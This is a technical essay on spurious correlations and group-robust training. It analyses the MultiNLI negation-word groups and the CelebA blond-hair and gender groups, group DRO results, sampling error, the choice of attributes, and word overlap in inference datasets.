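Always answering "entailment" would be right for 33.4% of pairs, so using the negation words adds less than five percentage points. It can't add more because only 7.1% of pairs contain one of the words, and the rule is little better than a guess on the rest. In the hypothesis-only experiments on MultiNLI, fastText was 17 to 19 points more accurate than always choosing the most frequent label. Those experiments used the official split, so the comparison is rough, but the four words can account for only part of what a model can learn from the hypothesis alone.

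The rule scores 100% on two groups, contradictions with a negation word and entailments without one, and 0% on the other four. A negation word changes the rule's prediction, though only for a small part of the data, whereas the best rule based on gender alone in CelebA predicted the same label for everyone.

Standard training minimizes mean loss, and using the negation words lowers that loss only modestly. A model that gives every label a probability of about a third has a mean loss of 1.10. Using the negation words reduces this to 1.07, a smaller gain than from using gender in CelebA. For the negated pairs alone, however, the mean loss falls from about 1.10 to 0.71.

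The odds calculation used for CelebA shows how a negation word could affect the prediction for an individual pair. The odds of contradiction to entailment are 0.85 to 1 without a negation word and 7.3 to 1 with one. A model that multiplied the 7.3 to 1 odds by the evidence from the rest of the pair would rate entailment as more likely than contradiction only if that evidence favoured entailment by a factor of more than 7.3.

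It was reasonable to assume that the evidence for hair looks the same whatever the person's gender, but the corresponding assumption fails for sentences with and without negation words. The hypothesis "Somebody was on the train" contradicts the premise "The train was empty", while "Nobody was on the train" follows from it. The words "was on the train" support contradiction in the first case and entailment in the second. Because the negation word changes what the other words are evidence for, a model can't weigh it separately from them.

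### Whether negation is spurious at all

As Eisenstein explains, Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that all simple correlations between input features and labels in language understanding are spurious. In a suitable dataset, no word would predict the label by itself, so pairs with negation words would be split evenly among the three labels. In MultiNLI, 76.1% of these pairs are contradictions, so on this view the correlation between negation and contradiction is spurious by definition.

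Joshi and colleagues reject the conclusion that a model should therefore not depend on the word. For a word $w$ and a label $y$, given the other words $c$, the probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) from their film-review example are

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{\text{no }w} \neq y \mid w, c, Y = y), \qquad \text{PS} = P(Y_{w} = y \mid \text{no } w, c, Y \neq y).$$

Here $Y_{w}$ is the label the example would have with the word, and $Y_{\text{no }w}$ is the label it would have with something else in its place. PN is defined for examples that have both the word and the label, and PS for examples that have neither. To describe a word in general, Joshi and colleagues average each probability over the contexts where that probability applies.

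In Joshi and colleagues' example for inference, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The word "not" is necessary here because a reader who can't see it can't tell whether the pair is a contradiction. In other pairs it is unnecessary. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", her anger makes the pair a contradiction with or without "not". On average, though, Joshi and colleagues classify negation as necessary but not sufficient.

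Joshi and colleagues also attribute the correlation in inference datasets both to the meaning of the negation word, which affects the label, and to workers' inclination to negate a premise when they needed a contradiction.

Negating a whole hypothesis swaps the entailment and contradiction labels and leaves neutral unchanged. If workers had negated sentences without regard to the label, negation would have had no overall association with contradiction, so the excess of contradictions must come largely from which sentences they chose to negate. A model therefore has to account for the word "nobody", but it shouldn't predict contradiction three times out of four just because the word is present.

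The same logic complicates the claim that negation is not sufficient. Adding negation to an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction, while adding it to a neutral one does not. With the two labels equally common, the average PS of whole-sentence negation should be around one half, which is well short of sufficient but well above zero.

It is less certain whether negation is usually necessary in practice. Joshi and colleagues mostly rely on knowledge of the language to classify features, since measuring PN requires people to relabel altered examples. Hossain and colleagues examined examples by hand and called a negation important if removing it would change the correct answer. In one set of commonsense questions, 45.1% of negations were unimportant, and in several other datasets nearly all were. But negation has little effect on the answer in some of those tasks, such as one that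 asks whether two sentences use a word like "intention" in the same sense.

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes more direct evidence from a 2020 analysis, also led by Hossain, of MultiNLI, SNLI and a smaller inference dataset. The analysis found few negations, and removing one often left the label unchanged. This result counts against treating negation as necessary in every pair. The analysis doesn't give a figure for the four words in MultiNLI's hypotheses, which could be necessary more often than negation in general.

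Models trained on these datasets also have trouble when negation does matter. *ScoNe* (2023), a benchmark for reasoning with negation, reviews earlier tests in which negation reverses an inference. For example, "She has a dog" entails "She has an animal", but "She has no animal" entails "She has no dog". BERT, a language model that researchers often use for MultiNLI, failed two such tests after training on SNLI and MultiNLI. It succeeded after further training on examples of this kind, so it was able to learn the pattern but had not learned it from the original training data.

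If negation is necessary, a researcher can't test for reliance on it by deleting the word and requiring the same answer, because the correct answer may have changed. Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing examples that share the feature but have different labels. MultiNLI's three negated groups allow this comparison, but they must also differ in other words, and some of those combinations may be inherently hard. For example, recognizing an entailment with "nobody" may require noticing a negation in the premise, or knowing that an empty train has no passengers. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this problem with word overlap, not negation, so the argument extends to the four negation words only by analogy.

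Low accuracy on negated entailments can therefore mean that the model treats the negation word as proof of a contradiction, or that it fails to capture how the word affects that sentence's meaning. The model's errors would help distinguish the two. If it treats negation as proof, it should mislabel negated entailments as contradictions and do very well on negated contradictions. A model that overlooks the word should also make mistakes on negated contradictions, because it would process "The shop sold no food" as "The shop sold food".

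## The 2020 experiment that set the reference gaps

Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with group DRO on CelebA and MultiNLI, and later papers use their results as reference figures. For example, *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes a method that needs no group labels for training examples, and it takes its group DRO accuracies for both datasets directly from that comparison.

### The models and the three training regimes

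Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for CelebA and BERT for MultiNLI, both already trained on other data. They trained each network further on the new task, with either standard training or group DRO, and measured average and worst-group accuracy. They repeated this in three regimes that differ in how closely the network can fit the training examples.

Training to convergence means continuing until the network has practically stopped improving on the training set. The 2020 experiment ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. Image researchers commonly train this long, but people who adapt BERT usually stop after a few epochs because average test accuracy levels off quickly.

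A weight penalty makes large parameter values costly. For standard training, the network then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual value for ResNet-50 is 0.0001, and Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 0.1 for CelebA. They also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a tenth so that training stayed stable. For MultiNLI they tried seven penalties between 0.01 and 10, but worst-group accuracy was similar or worse, so the table below has no such row.

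Early stopping means ending training before the network has fitted all the training data, here after one epoch for CelebA and three for MultiNLI. Like the penalty, it is a form of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit that data.

| Dataset and regime | Method | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, convergence | Standard | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
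| | Group DRO | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | Standard | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| | Group DRO | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | Standard | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| | Group DRO | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, convergence | Standard | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | Standard | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
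| | Group DRO | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

At convergence, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is no better than standard training's on CelebA and 0.7 points higher on MultiNLI. With early stopping, it is 63.3 points higher on CelebA and 11.7 points higher on MultiNLI. The CelebA gap overstates group DRO's advantage, though, because early stopping made standard training worse.

To compare standard training and group DRO more fairly, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and numbers of epochs and kept the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Standard training then reached 47.8% on CelebA's worst group and 66.4% on MultiNLI's, with average accuracies of 94.9% and 82.8%. Group DRO reached 88.9% and 77.7% on the worst groups, with averages of 92.9% and 81.4%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was thus 47.1 points on CelebA and 16.4 on MultiNLI for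 standard training, and about 4 points on each for group DRO.

### Why group DRO fails at convergence

At convergence, a network trained the standard way correctly classifies all but one or two of the 1,387 blond men in CelebA's training set, but only 74 of the 180 in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues call the difference between training and test performance the generalization gap. In accuracy, the gap is 5.2 percentage points for CelebA as a whole and 58.8 points for blond men, the worst group. On MultiNLI, it is 17.4 points overall and 34.2 points for the worst group.

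Memorization would explain this. The network may have learned a rule that combines hair colour and gender, which works for most pictures but misclassifies many blond men as not blond. A large network can correct these mistakes one at a time during training by memorizing details of the individual pictures, such as a face or background. Those details don't help on the test set, which shows different people, so the predictions there depend on the rule. Non-blond men rarely need such exceptions because the rule already classifies them correctly. The accuracies fit this account, but they don't show which details the network used.

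In *Just Train Twice*, a network trained on CelebA for one epoch with a strong penalty misclassified 94.7% of the blond men in the training set. The paper's other figures imply that it also misclassified about half of the blond women, even though they follow the correlation. The paper suggests this is because the blond label is rare, so gender is probably not the only reason the network misclassifies blond men this early in training.

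Group DRO can't close the generalization gap at convergence, because its objective depends only on the training loss, which is by then close to zero in every group.

On Waterbirds, both methods fit every training example at convergence, but group DRO got 76.9% of the worst test group right and standard training got 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement in this regime, which is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but not of Waterbirds. Two networks that fit the same training set perfectly can still behave differently on new examples, and the objective may affect which network training produces.

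### Which group each objective gives up

Adding regularization to standard training lowers test accuracy for blond men from 41.1% to 37.8% with a strong penalty and to 25.0% with early stopping, while average accuracy hardly changes. The strong penalty shrinks the group's generalization gap from 58.8 points to 2.6, but only because the group's training accuracy falls to 40.4%.

When the network can't fit every example, the objective determines which mistakes remain. Blond men have only 0.85% of the weight in the mean loss, so standard training leaves errors on them when that allows small improvements on other groups. This tradeoff is reasonable if new data have the same group proportions. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) compares this kind of correlation to the prevalence of a disease, which helps a doctor interpret an imperfect test. Group DRO minimizes the highest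 group loss, so improvements on other groups can't make up for a high loss on blond men.

Under the strong penalty, standard training gets 95.7% of all training pictures right but only 40.4% of the pictures of blond men. With the same penalty, group DRO gets 95.0% of all training pictures right and at least 93.4% in every group. It therefore gets at least 735 more pictures of blond men right but about 1,100 fewer pictures overall, so it makes roughly 1,900 more mistakes in the other three groups.

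This improvement largely carries over to the test set, where group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 86.7%. On CelebA, then, group DRO needs the regularization, and regularization without group DRO makes the worst group worse. (With early stopping, CelebA accuracies are higher on the test set than on the training set. One possible reason is that the training figures include predictions from earlier in the single epoch, when the network had learned less.)

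Poor fit and poor generalization are harder to separate on MultiNLI. After three epochs of standard training, worst-group accuracy is 78.6% on the training set and 66.0% on the test set, so the network both fits the group less well and generalizes poorly on it. Group DRO raises the training accuracy to 83.3% and narrows the generalization gap from 12.6 points to 5.6.

Even a regularized network tends to generalize worse on small groups. In Waterbirds, with a strong penalty and group DRO, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding a term to each group's training loss:

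$$\hat\theta_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. The extra term is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women, so the algorithm keeps prioritizing blond men after their training loss has fallen to the level of the other groups. The term would have no effect in standard training because it would only add a constant to the objective.

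### CelebA: accuracy in each group

Sagawa and colleagues give only the average and the lowest group accuracy in their tables, but other papers give all four group accuracies. In the next table, the ResNet-50 results come from *Just Train Twice*. The others come from *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), who trained ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, once with each method.

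| Group | Standard, ResNet-50 | Standard, ResNet-18 | Group DRO, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 47.2% | 42.8% | 80.0% |
| Blond women | 89.1% | 83.3% | 92.1% |
| Non-blond women | 95.1% | 95.9% | 90.9% |
| Non-blond men | 99.3% | 99.3% | 91.2% |

Under standard training, both networks are about 41 points less accurate on blond men than on blond women, who have the same rare label. On non-blond people, the networks are slightly more accurate on men. A network that treats being male as evidence against blond hair would produce this pattern.

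Networks with similar worst-group accuracy can differ a good deal in the other groups. A ResNet-18 in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), also with standard training, correctly classified 50.2% of blond men, 98.9% of blond women and only 78.5% of non-blond women. Its average accuracy was 89.4%. It was much more likely to predict "blond" for women, and its accuracy was 48.7 points higher for blond women than for blond men.

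In the results of Shrestha and colleagues, group DRO classified 67 more blond men and 218 more blond women correctly than standard training did, but it misclassified about 490 more non-blond women and 610 more non-blond men. Most of the change thus comes from predicting "blond" more often. The error rate on non-blond men rose from 0.7% to 8.8%, and average accuracy on the test set fell from about 95.1% to 91.1%.

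If all four groups were equally common, group DRO would have the higher average accuracy, at 88.5% compared with 80.3% for standard training. But blond men make up only 0.9% of the test pictures. Their share would have to rise to about 11%, with the other three groups keeping their present proportions to one another, before group DRO had the higher average.

### MultiNLI: the lowest group is not the smallest

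MultiNLI's smallest group is entailments with a negation word, but standard training gives the lowest accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation word. The next table combines the accuracies in *Just Train Twice* with the test counts listed by LaBonte and colleagues. The error counts are calculated from these figures and rounded.

| Group | Test pairs | Accuracy, standard training | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
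| Neutral, negation | 1,148 | 67.9% | 370 |
| Contradiction, no negation | 34,597 | 77.0% | 7,960 |
| Entailment, negation | 886 | 80.4% | 170 |
| Neutral, no negation | 39,930 | 81.8% | 7,270 |
| Entailment, no negation | 40,496 | 86.1% | 5,630 |
| Contradiction, negation | 6,655 | 94.5% | 370 |

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, also write that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation. The team includes three of the four researchers behind the original experiment and used the same data split and settings. Their standard model got about 65% of neutral pairs with negation right and 77% of the next-lowest group, which suggests that the 65.7% and 66.4% in the original experiment refer to the same group. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT also did worst on this group, getting 62.1% of it right on part of the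 official development set, so the result does not depend on the new split.

The network is 12.5 points more accurate on entailments with a negation word than on neutral pairs with one, the opposite of what group size and the strength of the correlation would predict. Among training pairs with a negation word, contradictions outnumber entailments by 7.3 to 1 and neutral pairs by 5.6 to 1, so a model that relied on these odds would be more biased against entailment.

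Part of the difference has nothing to do with negation, because neutral pairs are also harder without it. Comparing pairs with the same label accounts for this. Accuracy is 13.9 points lower for neutral pairs with a negation word than for those without one, and 5.7 points lower for entailments, but 17.5 points higher for contradictions. Neutral pairs may show a larger drop than entailments because many entailed hypotheses restate part of the premise, which is strong evidence against a contradiction. The premise of a neutral pair leaves the question open, so the network may have less evidence to outweigh the negation word.

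The network's high accuracy on negated contradictions suggests that it doesn't simply overlook negation. It may treat negation as a sign of contradiction, but contradictions with "nobody" or "nothing" may also be easier to recognize than those without negation. The accuracies alone don't show how many of the wrong answers on neutral and entailed pairs were "contradiction".

In MultiNLI, contradictions without a negation word have the second-lowest accuracy and are one of the largest groups. They account for more than a third of all errors, while the two minority groups together account for about 2.5%. A network that relies on negation words to identify contradictions would also do poorly on this group. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect these errors as long as accuracy on negated neutral pairs is lower. In CelebA, by contrast, accuracy on the second-lowest group is about 40 points higher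 than on blond men.

### How confident the mistakes are

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the errors in the worst group are low-confidence predictions. They let standard models abstain from their least confident predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. If most errors were low-confidence, accuracy in every group should rise.

On MultiNLI, accuracy in the worst group rose slowly as the model abstained more. When the model answered only the half of the whole test set it was most confident about, accuracy went from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On CelebA, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more, but accuracy in the worst group, blond men, fell because the model was more likely to be wrong about them when it was more confident.

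A network that uses gender as prior evidence would make such confident mistakes. With prior odds of 1 to 48 that a man is blond, it should still be about 91% confident that he is not blond when his hair's appearance is 5 times as likely for a blond man as for a man who isn't blond. For the network to be 91% confident that he is blond, that ratio would have to be nearly 500. Wrong labels in the dataset could also cause confident correct answers to be counted as mistakes.

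Jones and colleagues found that when models were trained with group DRO, abstaining generally raised accuracy in every group. The exceptions were mostly at very low coverage, where the models answered so few examples that the figures are noisy.

### Sampling error in the small groups

A network that got all 180 blond men in CelebA's test set wrong would have an average only 0.4 points below that of a network that got 47.2% of them right and did equally well on everyone else. The group's own accuracy is more informative but less precise. If a model has a true accuracy of $p$ on a group and the test set contains $n$ independent examples from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

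$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues measured has a standard error of 3.7 points. Two standard errors on either side give a range from about 40% to 55%.

The 886 negated entailments are 0.7% of MultiNLI's test pairs, so getting all of them wrong would lower average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Each pair counts for 0.11 points of the group's own accuracy. Accuracy is 80.4% on this group, with a standard error of 1.3 points, and 67.9% on the 1,148 negated neutral pairs, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 12.5-point difference is more than six times its own standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

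Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors of 1.6 points for standard training and 1.4 for group DRO on MultiNLI's worst group. A group of 886 pairs would give those errors, whereas a group of 1,148 would give 1.4 and 1.2. Sagawa and colleagues probably used the size of the smallest group without checking that it also had the lowest accuracy. This possible mistake doesn't affect their conclusion, because group DRO's advantage of 11.3 points on MultiNLI is about five times the standard error of the difference. Its advantage of 41.1 points on CelebA is about nine times the corresponding standard error.

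Smaller differences are less reliable. Adding the term for group size raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 86.7% to 87.8%. If blond men were the lowest group both times, the model classified only two more pictures correctly, 158 instead of 156.

Across repeated experiments, standard training's accuracy on blond men ranges from 41.1% to 50.2% in the figures already mentioned, leaving aside the strong-penalty and early-stopping runs. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 45%, and 80% for group DRO. If all the papers used the official test set, they tested on the same 180 pictures. The standard error above then doesn't explain the spread, because it describes how the results might change with different blond men. In that case, the spread must come from the networks, the settings and chance in training, such as the order of the examples.

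Chance in training can affect worst-group accuracy as much as the choice of test pictures does. LaBonte and colleagues trained a network three times on CelebA with a variant of standard training that draws blond and non-blond pictures equally often. Worst-group accuracy averaged 67.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, or about ten test pictures of blond men. On MultiNLI, the same variant averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

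The problem is worse when researchers use MultiNLI's official development set. The worst group in *UNMASK* has only 87 pairs, so each pair is worth 1.15 percentage points of accuracy, and the standard error at 62.1% accuracy is 5.2 points. With RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, three training methods had the same worst-group accuracy, 77.01%, because each got an average of 67 of the 87 pairs right over three runs.

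## What happens when a different attribute is chosen

The reference gaps of 47 points on CelebA and 16 on MultiNLI each apply to one attribute that researchers chose. They can easily choose another in CelebA because every image already has labels for forty attributes.

### A proxy and four distractors

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with the wrong attribute. They repeated the CelebA experiment with the strong weight penalty, but replaced Male with Wearing Lipstick and added four traits they regarded as distractors (Eyeglasses, Smiling, Double Chin and Oval Face). Five yes/no traits and the hair label give $2^6 = 64$ groups, and group DRO minimized the highest loss among them. They evaluated the model on the original four groups, defined by hair colour and gender.

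Without gender labels, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the labels and 37.8% for standard training. It therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement over standard training that it achieved with the labels. If the worst group each time was blond men, who have 180 test pictures, the three models classified 142, 156 and 68 of them correctly.

Lipstick works as a proxy because few men wear it. The blond people without lipstick therefore include nearly all the blond men, together with some of the blond women. Suppose a fifth of the blond women in the training set, or 4,576, wear no lipstick. Blond men would then make up a share $s = 1{,}387/5{,}963$, or 23%, of this group, compared with 0.85% of the whole training set. The group's mean loss is

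$$L_{\text{group}} = s\,L_{\text{men}} + (1-s)\,L_{\text{women}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{\text{men}} \le \frac{L_{\text{group}}}{s},$$

because losses can't be negative. If group DRO brings the group's loss down to 0.2, the mean loss on blond men is at most 0.86. With gender as the attribute, $s$ would be 1 and the limit would be 0.2. The proxy still protects blond men, but less tightly, and the algorithm can also lower the group's loss by doing better on the women.

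The distractors divide the 1,387 blond men among 16 combinations, an average of 87 each, and some combinations must be much rarer than others. A group with a handful of pictures can have the highest loss because of one odd photograph or one wrong label, and group DRO then gives it a large weight. Sagawa and colleagues changed the proxy and the distractors together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed to the drop of 7.8 points. That drop is only about two standard errors if we treat the two measurements as independent.

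Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, give more direct evidence that extra attributes can lower group accuracy. They kept gender and added one other trait at a time, which makes eight groups, and measured the mean accuracy over the groups. For blond hair, group DRO reached 91.4% with gender alone. Adding Smiling, Wearing Necklace or Big Nose gave between 90.8% and 92.3%, and adding Young gave 88.0%. Accuracy was lower still with Wearing Lipstick (85.9%), No Beard (85.0%) and Heavy Makeup (81.1%). With Heavy Makeup, standard training did better than group DRO, at 83.6%.

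Lipstick, beards and heavy makeup nearly coincide with gender, so adding them creates almost empty groups, such as blond men with heavy makeup. The test groups also change with each added attribute, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, adding an attribute seems to reduce group accuracy only slightly unless it nearly duplicates one that group DRO already uses.

### Other labels with gender as the attribute

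*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) compared blond hair with one other label, heavy makeup. It measured accuracy on the groups that go against the correlation, which for hair colour are blond men and non-blond women, and weighted each group equally. With standard training, accuracy on these groups was 52.5% for hair colour and 33.8% for makeup, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

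Seo and colleagues used each of the other 39 traits as the label, with gender as the attribute. They dropped seven, including Bald and Mustache, because the smallest test group had fewer than ten pictures. For the remaining 32, they trained a ResNet-18 and subtracted the mean accuracy of the four groups from the overall accuracy. They counted a label as spuriously correlated with gender if the difference exceeded five points, which was true of 26 of the 32 labels.

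The next table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs. Class weighting puts more weight on training examples with the rarer label and uses no information about gender.

| Label | Overall minus mean group accuracy | Worst group, standard | Worst group, class weighting | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Chin | 31.3 points | 21.3% | 62.4% | 72.9% |
| Wearing Necklace | 30.7 | 2.7% | 30.4% | 24.3% |
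| Pale Skin | 25.3 | 36.6% | 85.4% | 87.7% |
| No Beard | 22.7 | 13.3% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| Heavy Makeup | 19.6 | 17.4% | 28.9% | 21.4% |
| Blond Hair | 15.3 | 41.0% | 53.6% | 87.9% |
| Young | 9.3 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 76.3% |
| Wearing Hat | 5.6 | 85.1% | 93.6% | 94.7% |
| Black Hair | under 5 | 75.5% | – | 80.7% |
| Attractive | under 5 | 63.6% | – | 66.3% |
| Smiling | under 5 | 88.5% | – | 88.5% |
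| Eyeglasses | under 5 | 96.2% | – | 97.6% |

Blond hair has the fourteenth-largest difference of the 26 labels, slightly below the average of 16.9 points. Seventeen of the labels have lower worst-group accuracy than blond hair under standard training. A researcher who paired gender with a random trait would therefore probably have found a difference too, often a larger one.

This kind of gap can also appear when neither the trait nor the model's predictions depend on gender. Suppose 5% of men and 5% of women have a certain trait, and a model always predicts that it is absent. The model's overall accuracy is 95%, but its mean group accuracy is 45 points lower, at 50%, because it is right about everyone in the two groups without the trait and wrong about everyone in the two groups with it.

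Class weighting helps distinguish the two causes. Across the 26 labels, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 36.8% to 58.0%, while group DRO reached 68.0%. Class weighting thus achieved about two thirds of group DRO's improvement without using gender. It achieved nearly all of the improvement for pale skin, but only about a quarter for blond hair, where group DRO's 34-point lead over class weighting was the largest for any of the 26 labels. The standard pair therefore has a gap of ordinary size, but group labels based on gender help more than usual in reducing it.

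### What predicts a gap

How common a label is helps predict whether it has a gap. Four of the six labels without a gap (Smiling, Attractive, High Cheekbones and Mouth Slightly Open) apply to roughly half of CelebA's pictures, so a model gains little by favouring one answer. The other two, glasses and hats, are much rarer, but they are easy to see, and standard training does well on both.

Under Seo and colleagues' rule, "Attractive" counts as a label without a gap because its overall accuracy is less than five points above the 76.1% mean of its four groups. Yet accuracy in the worst group is only 63.6%, while the other three groups average about 80%.

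The importance of visibility fits an argument by Nam and colleagues. They hold that a correlated attribute does harm only if it is easier to learn than the label. To test this, they coloured images of handwritten digits so that 99% of the examples of each digit had one particular colour. They then scored models on a test set in which all combinations were equally common:

| Label | Spurious attribute | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
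|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object in a photograph | Type of image distortion | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Type of image distortion | Object in a photograph | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Swapping the roles leaves the strength of the correlation unchanged, so the correlation alone can't explain the difference. A network learns to use the colour before it learns to recognise digits, and training then puts little pressure on it to improve on the colour rule. Nam and colleagues found that in the harmful cases, the loss on examples that followed the correlation quickly fell to zero, while the loss on the others rose at first. When they reversed the roles, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

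They didn't repeat the swap on CelebA, but Seo and colleagues tested all pairs among eight traits there and found a similar asymmetry. There was a gap when Chubby was the label and Heavy Makeup the attribute, but not when the two were swapped. With Heavy Makeup as the label, Male and Wearing Lipstick also produced gaps, while Young and Double Chin did not. These results are weaker evidence for the argument about ease of learning, because Chubby is also a much rarer label than Heavy Makeup, and rarity alone can produce such a gap.

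Some large accuracy gaps may come from labels that are hard to define or groups that are too small. *Bias Mimicking* (2022), which proposes a sampling method to reduce bias, leaves heavy makeup out of its experiments on the grounds that people from different cultures may judge makeup differently, lighting and pose affect how it looks, and the minority group in the test set is small. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on this label by only four points. Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about what counts as heavy.

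The group with the lowest accuracy for No Beard is tiny. Most of the worst-group accuracies Seo and colleagues report for that label are multiples of 3.3 points, which would fit a group of ten pictures with results averaged over three runs. If so, the 13.3% for standard training means that the model classified one or two pictures correctly per run.

It is unclear whether a model should ignore gender when predicting Young. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) classifies this label as dependent on gender expression, after an inspection of the pictures. If the labellers judged youth by different standards for men and women, a model needs gender to reproduce their labels. Any objection to the model's use of gender would then apply equally to the labels.

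### Versions of CelebA with a chosen correlation

Researchers can also keep blond hair and gender as the attributes but change how strongly they are correlated by choosing which photographs to include.

*HSFM* uses two resampled versions of CelebA. The first follows earlier work and keeps all the blond training pictures but only 24,267 of the 138,503 non-blond ones, so that both labels are equally common. Balancing the labels this way raises their correlation coefficient with gender from 0.31 to 0.48.

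The second version, CelebA\*, has two groups of 5,000 training pictures and two of 100, and its coefficient is 0.96. *HSFM* says it was made to have two minority groups instead of one and to avoid processing the whole dataset with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. A simple classifier trained in the standard way on CLIP's features got 74.5% of the test pictures right on average and 50.0% in the worst group.

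The gap of 24.5 points is about half the reference gap, although the correlation is three times as strong. The two results come from different networks, and their averages are taken over different mixes of groups. CelebA\* has 100 test pictures from each group, so poor accuracy on the minority groups pulls the average down. The original test set has too few blond men to affect its average much. Gaps on the two versions therefore can't be compared directly.

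CelebA\* gives researchers more control. Gender predicts hair color much better than in the original dataset, and experiments take less compute because the training set is small. But CelebA\* keeps only 100 of the 71,629 non-blond women, and a training set in which nearly every woman is blond no longer resembles an ordinary collection of celebrity photographs. The test is also less precise, since the standard error at 50% accuracy is five percentage points for a group of 100 pictures.

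Resampling also makes it easy to mix up results from different versions of the training set. *HSFM* trains its method on the version with balanced labels and compares it with a group DRO model that scored 88.9% on the worst group and 92.9% on average. These figures and their error margins are identical to those that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the full training set.

Whoever resamples the data must also decide whether the validation set should have the same correlation as the training set. In CelebA\*, the validation set has 100 pictures from each group, although the training set is extremely unbalanced. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, object to validation sets with plenty of minority examples because they make it easier to choose good settings than it would be in practice. They built small image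 datasets with a very strong correlation in both the training and validation sets, which left too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. This is closer to fields such as medicine, where data are scarce, but it makes comparisons between methods noisier.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, instead change how the data is split, so that the minority group has a different make-up in training and test. In CelebA, this could mean training on one kind of blond man and testing on another. They report that existing methods failed badly on such splits of standard benchmarks, while their own method, which allows for changes within each group, did well. The examples are still real, but a researcher now has to choose a second attribute that varies within the minority group.

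### Word overlap in MultiNLI

The main alternative to negation in MultiNLI is word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Entailed hypotheses often restate part of the premise, as in the example about the Boston Center controller, so high overlap is associated with entailment. But the same words can describe a different event. "The editor thanked the printer" doesn't entail "The printer thanked the editor".

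*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models rely on word overlap, using a separate test set built from sentence templates. In every pair, all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only some pairs. BERT and other models trained on MultiNLI usually answered "entailment" in both cases, so they did well on the entailed pairs and far worse than chance on many of the others.

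Unlike negation, word overlap is a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a cut-off to form groups. Overlap is also a relation between the two sentences, so the experiments that led researchers to the negation words could not have revealed it, because they used only the hypothesis.

Sagawa and colleagues didn't test whether the model they trained with group DRO on the negation groups still relied on overlap, and the group DRO objective gives little reason to expect that it relied on overlap less. A hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise can contain a negation word such as "nobody" only if the premise contains it too, so most misleading pairs with complete overlap must be in the large groups without a negation word. Suppose 600 of the 57,498 contradictions without a negation word have complete overlap. If the model's loss on those 600 pairs rose by 1.0, the group's mean loss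 would rise by only about 0.01, and group DRO would hardly change the group's weight.

Training for negation could even increase a model's reliance on overlap. To classify negated entailments correctly, the model needs some evidence against contradiction, and a hypothesis that repeats the premise provides it. Testing the same model on both attributes could settle whether this happens.

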